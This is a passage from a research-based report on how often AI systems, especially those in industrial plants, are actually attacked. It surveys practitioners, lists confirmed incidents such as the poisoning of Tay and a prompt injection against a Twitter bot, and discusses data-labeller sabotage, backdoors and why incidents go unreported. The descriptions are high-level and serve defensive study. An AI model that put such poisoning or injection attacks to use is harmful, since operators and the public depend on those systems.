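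Nobody chose physical attacks that fool a model through its camera or other sensors. The researchers suggest this may be because the organisations had no physical components such as cars or drones. Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity firms and only one processed food, so the study is weak evidence even of what plant operators fear.

Participants in the 2022 survey also estimated the risk of an attack on their own AI systems in the following 12 months. About half thought an attack was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2 per cent thought it likely or very likely. The survey did not follow participants to check these guesses.

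### Confirmed incidents

Tuovinen and Halunen (2024), in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, tried to separate real attacks from demonstrations. In November 2023 they searched four collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with CISA's catalogue of exploited software flaws and a European database of cyber incidents. They accepted a case only if it met four conditions:

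- A reliable source described a real event.
- Someone deliberately exploited a weakness.
- The attack caused demonstrable harm.
- The weakness was in an AI component, and not just in ordinary software around it.

Six cases met all four conditions.

| Target | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Taught it offensive language through messages | Users saw hate speech |
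| Facebook's fact-checking filters | Slightly altered banned posts | Users saw false claims about COVID-19 |
| The remoteli.io bot on Twitter | Hid instructions in messages to the bot | The bot posted what they told it to |
| TikTok's moderation system | Uploaded many versions of a suicide video | Users saw the video |
| A Chinese local tax system | Hijacked the camera feed for face recognition | $77 million in fraudulent invoices |
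| PyTorch, a machine-learning library | Replaced a component with malicious code | An unknown number of users downloaded it |

Only the attack on Tay was data poisoning. Most of the others deceived a finished model. The PyTorch attackers reached the software people use to build models, but the researchers' summary mentions no altered training data or parameters.

Another 27 cases met three of the conditions fully and the fourth in part. Most were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Eight more lacked enough detail to judge. Some of these 35 cases involved physical systems, including attacks on autonomous vehicles and customer-service robots. An intruder could take over the robots' sensors or functions. Tuovinen and Halunen do not report whether any of the 35 cases involved corrupted training data or parameters.

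They take their result as a sign that the problem was small at the time, but accept that they probably missed some cases. Their conditions alone would have excluded some of the attacks that matter most to a plant. For example, they would have excluded a poisoned detector that had not yet missed an attack, because it had caused no demonstrable harm. They also searched the two general cybersecurity databases for words such as "model", "poison" and "prompt", which an engineer describing a faulty level sensor would have had no reason to use.

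The search is also almost three years old. At the time, the AI Incident Database, a collection of news and research reports about harm from AI, held about 650 incidents. By March 2026 it held 1,366, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so about half of them were added after the search. The search also did not cover the reports that industrial operators file about their own incidents, or ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. It therefore can't show whether a confirmed case in a physical system has come to light since.

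### What the databases can and cannot count

The main databases differ greatly in size and purpose. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine of them in June 2025. The largest was the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, with more than 4,500 entries, while ATLAS had 31 case studies. Five relied on public information such as research papers and news stories, three accepted direct submissions, and one consisted of anonymous reports.

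Collections that rely on news reports are more likely to include attacks that the public can see. A chatbot that insults people makes headlines within hours, but a water company can quietly replace a corrupted detector without any news coverage. Some collections also cover much more than attacks. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), the AIAAIC repository, one of the four AI collections in the 2023 search, emphasises broad effects such as lost jobs, environmental damage and misleading marketing. The total number of incidents in a collection therefore does not show how many were attacks.

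Researchers can also easily count the same event several times. The 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database came from 5,499 reports, about four per incident. Most reports contain only basic details, so researchers often cannot tell from the database entry alone whether someone attacked the training data, the parameters or the inputs.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled the anonymous collection in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combining earlier reports with new ones for a total of 32 security incidents. Many resulted from failures to follow established security and privacy practice, which fits the engineers' view that ordinary controls matter most. The researchers also found that published accounts usually leave out crucial information about the company and its AI system. A rate cannot be calculated from these incidents because there is no count of the organisations that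 could have reported one.

### Tay and the data labellers

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from the messages people sent it. Users coordinated to send it large numbers of hateful messages, and within 16 hours, according to Paleyes and colleagues, a troubling share of Tay's own messages were abusive. Microsoft then took it offline.

The attackers used the channel Tay was supposed to learn from, so they needed no stolen password or knowledge of the model's parameters. A compromised sensor similarly uses an approved connection to a plant's historian. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will poison a model when doing so is easy and amusing.

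Attackers have much less opportunity to poison a model in an industrial plant than they had with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Thousands of strangers could write to Tay and see at once whether their messages had worked. Someone attacking a plant has to reach a sensor or a data store, wait for the model to be retrained, and usually has no way to see the result.

The sabotage by data labellers is more relevant to physical systems, because companies that develop driving systems also hire outside firms to label images. The saboteurs had permission to change the labels, so network zones and passwords would not have stopped them. A second labeller working independently on a sample of the images might have exposed the sabotage. But this is a single anonymous account of a digital project, and a disgruntled employee who mislabels images may not want to cause a physical accident.

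### Why there are so few reports

The simplest explanation is that there are few attacks. Attackers often have easier methods, as the sceptics argue, and many organisations give them little access to the training data. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, participants' most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the data (14 answers). Eight answers doubted that anyone would want to attack. The incidents participants described also suggest that attacks are few, since data breaches and other ordinary security problems outnumbered attacks on models by ten to five.

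Poor detection is also plausible. Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The researchers also found that most security engineers could neither detect nor respond to attacks on models. Those interviews are more than six years old, and tools have improved since. Even so, if few models are poisoned, most of a scanner's alarms will be false, and operators may learn to ignore it.

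In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers, on a scale of up to 100, clustered around 50, and the researchers considered them too uninformative to use. Practitioners may not know whether they would notice an attack.

Confusing attacks with faults can hide real attacks or create false reports. One participant in the 2022 survey described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a single family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The team traced the problem to a badly configured filter, but a less careful team might have reported an attack. In a plant, sensors drift and pumps wear out, so an engineer who finds a false reading has good reason to suspect the instrument first and might overlook a real attack.

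The lack of a general duty to disclose attacks probably also lowers the public count. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the main international list of software vulnerabilities depends on voluntary, unpaid submissions. They also say that whether an AI incident must be reported under the EU's AI Act depends on the harm it caused, not on whether an attacker caused it. Under such a rule, an operator who removed a backdoor before it did any damage might have nothing to report. Some operators must report cyber incidents under other laws, but confidential reports to a regulator do not add to the public count.

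Companies have their own reasons not to disclose attacks. An outside investigator may need a model's parameters and training data to confirm that the model was poisoned, but the owner usually treats these as trade secrets. Responsibility can also be unclear when one company supplies the data, another trains the model and a third uses it.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the current evidence is not enough to show how much each contributes. For physical systems, the main reason for the lack of public reports may well be that attacks are rare, since they require so much access and expertise. But the lack of reports is weak evidence of this when hardly anyone is checking the models.

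### Records that would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Useful records | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Few attacks | Thorough audits of randomly chosen models and their training data | Auditors find almost no attacks |
| Poor detection | The same audits, and harmless test attacks on copies of the systems | Auditors find attacks that operators had missed, or operators miss most of the tests |
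| Confusion with faults | Saved parameters, training data and sensor readings from past malfunctions | New investigations find attacks among the supposed faults |
| Little disclosure | Confidential reports to regulators or insurers | Confidential reports greatly outnumber public ones |

Random audits would be the most valuable because they could produce a rate. If auditors examine *n* randomly chosen models and find no attacks, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of corrupted models is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 1 per cent for 300 models and 0.1 per cent for 3,000.

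This calculation assumes that the audit detects every attack. An operator who kept an approved copy of the model can come close to that for parameter tampering, but it is much harder for poisoning. If the audit detected only half of the corrupted models, it would have to cover twice as many models to support the same conclusion.

Comparing two incomplete lists can also give a rough estimate of how many cases are missing from both. Suppose a regulator holds 20 confidential reports, a public database holds ten, and five attacks appear in both. The public database contains a quarter of the regulator's cases. If it also contains a quarter of all cases, the total is 10 / 0.25 = 40. The two lists together contain 25 different attacks, so 15 would be on neither list. The method works only if being on one list makes an attack no more likely to be on the other. Serious accidents would probably appear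 on both, which would make the estimate too low.

Comparing incidents depends on consistent records. Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard set of details for each incident, including the stage of the model's life when the attack took place, who had access to the data and the model, what defences were in place, whether the attacker acted deliberately, and where the data, parameters and code came from. During early trials, the researchers added a question about whether the system was cyber-physical, which would let others find the relevant cases without reading every report.

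In one trial, three of the researchers separately filled in the form for five incidents. They measured agreement by dividing the number of labels the coders shared by the number any of them used. The average was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about the type of harm and whether the same attack would work on other systems. When ChatGPT filled in the form, its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, so the researchers recommend using language models only to assist people.

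Early reviewers complained that the form was bureaucratic and included questions that the person reporting might be unable or unwilling to answer. A shorter form for plants could cover the model's version, the date of its last retraining, the sensors that supplied the data and whether the operator had saved the altered parameters. An operator could record most of this automatically before anything went wrong.
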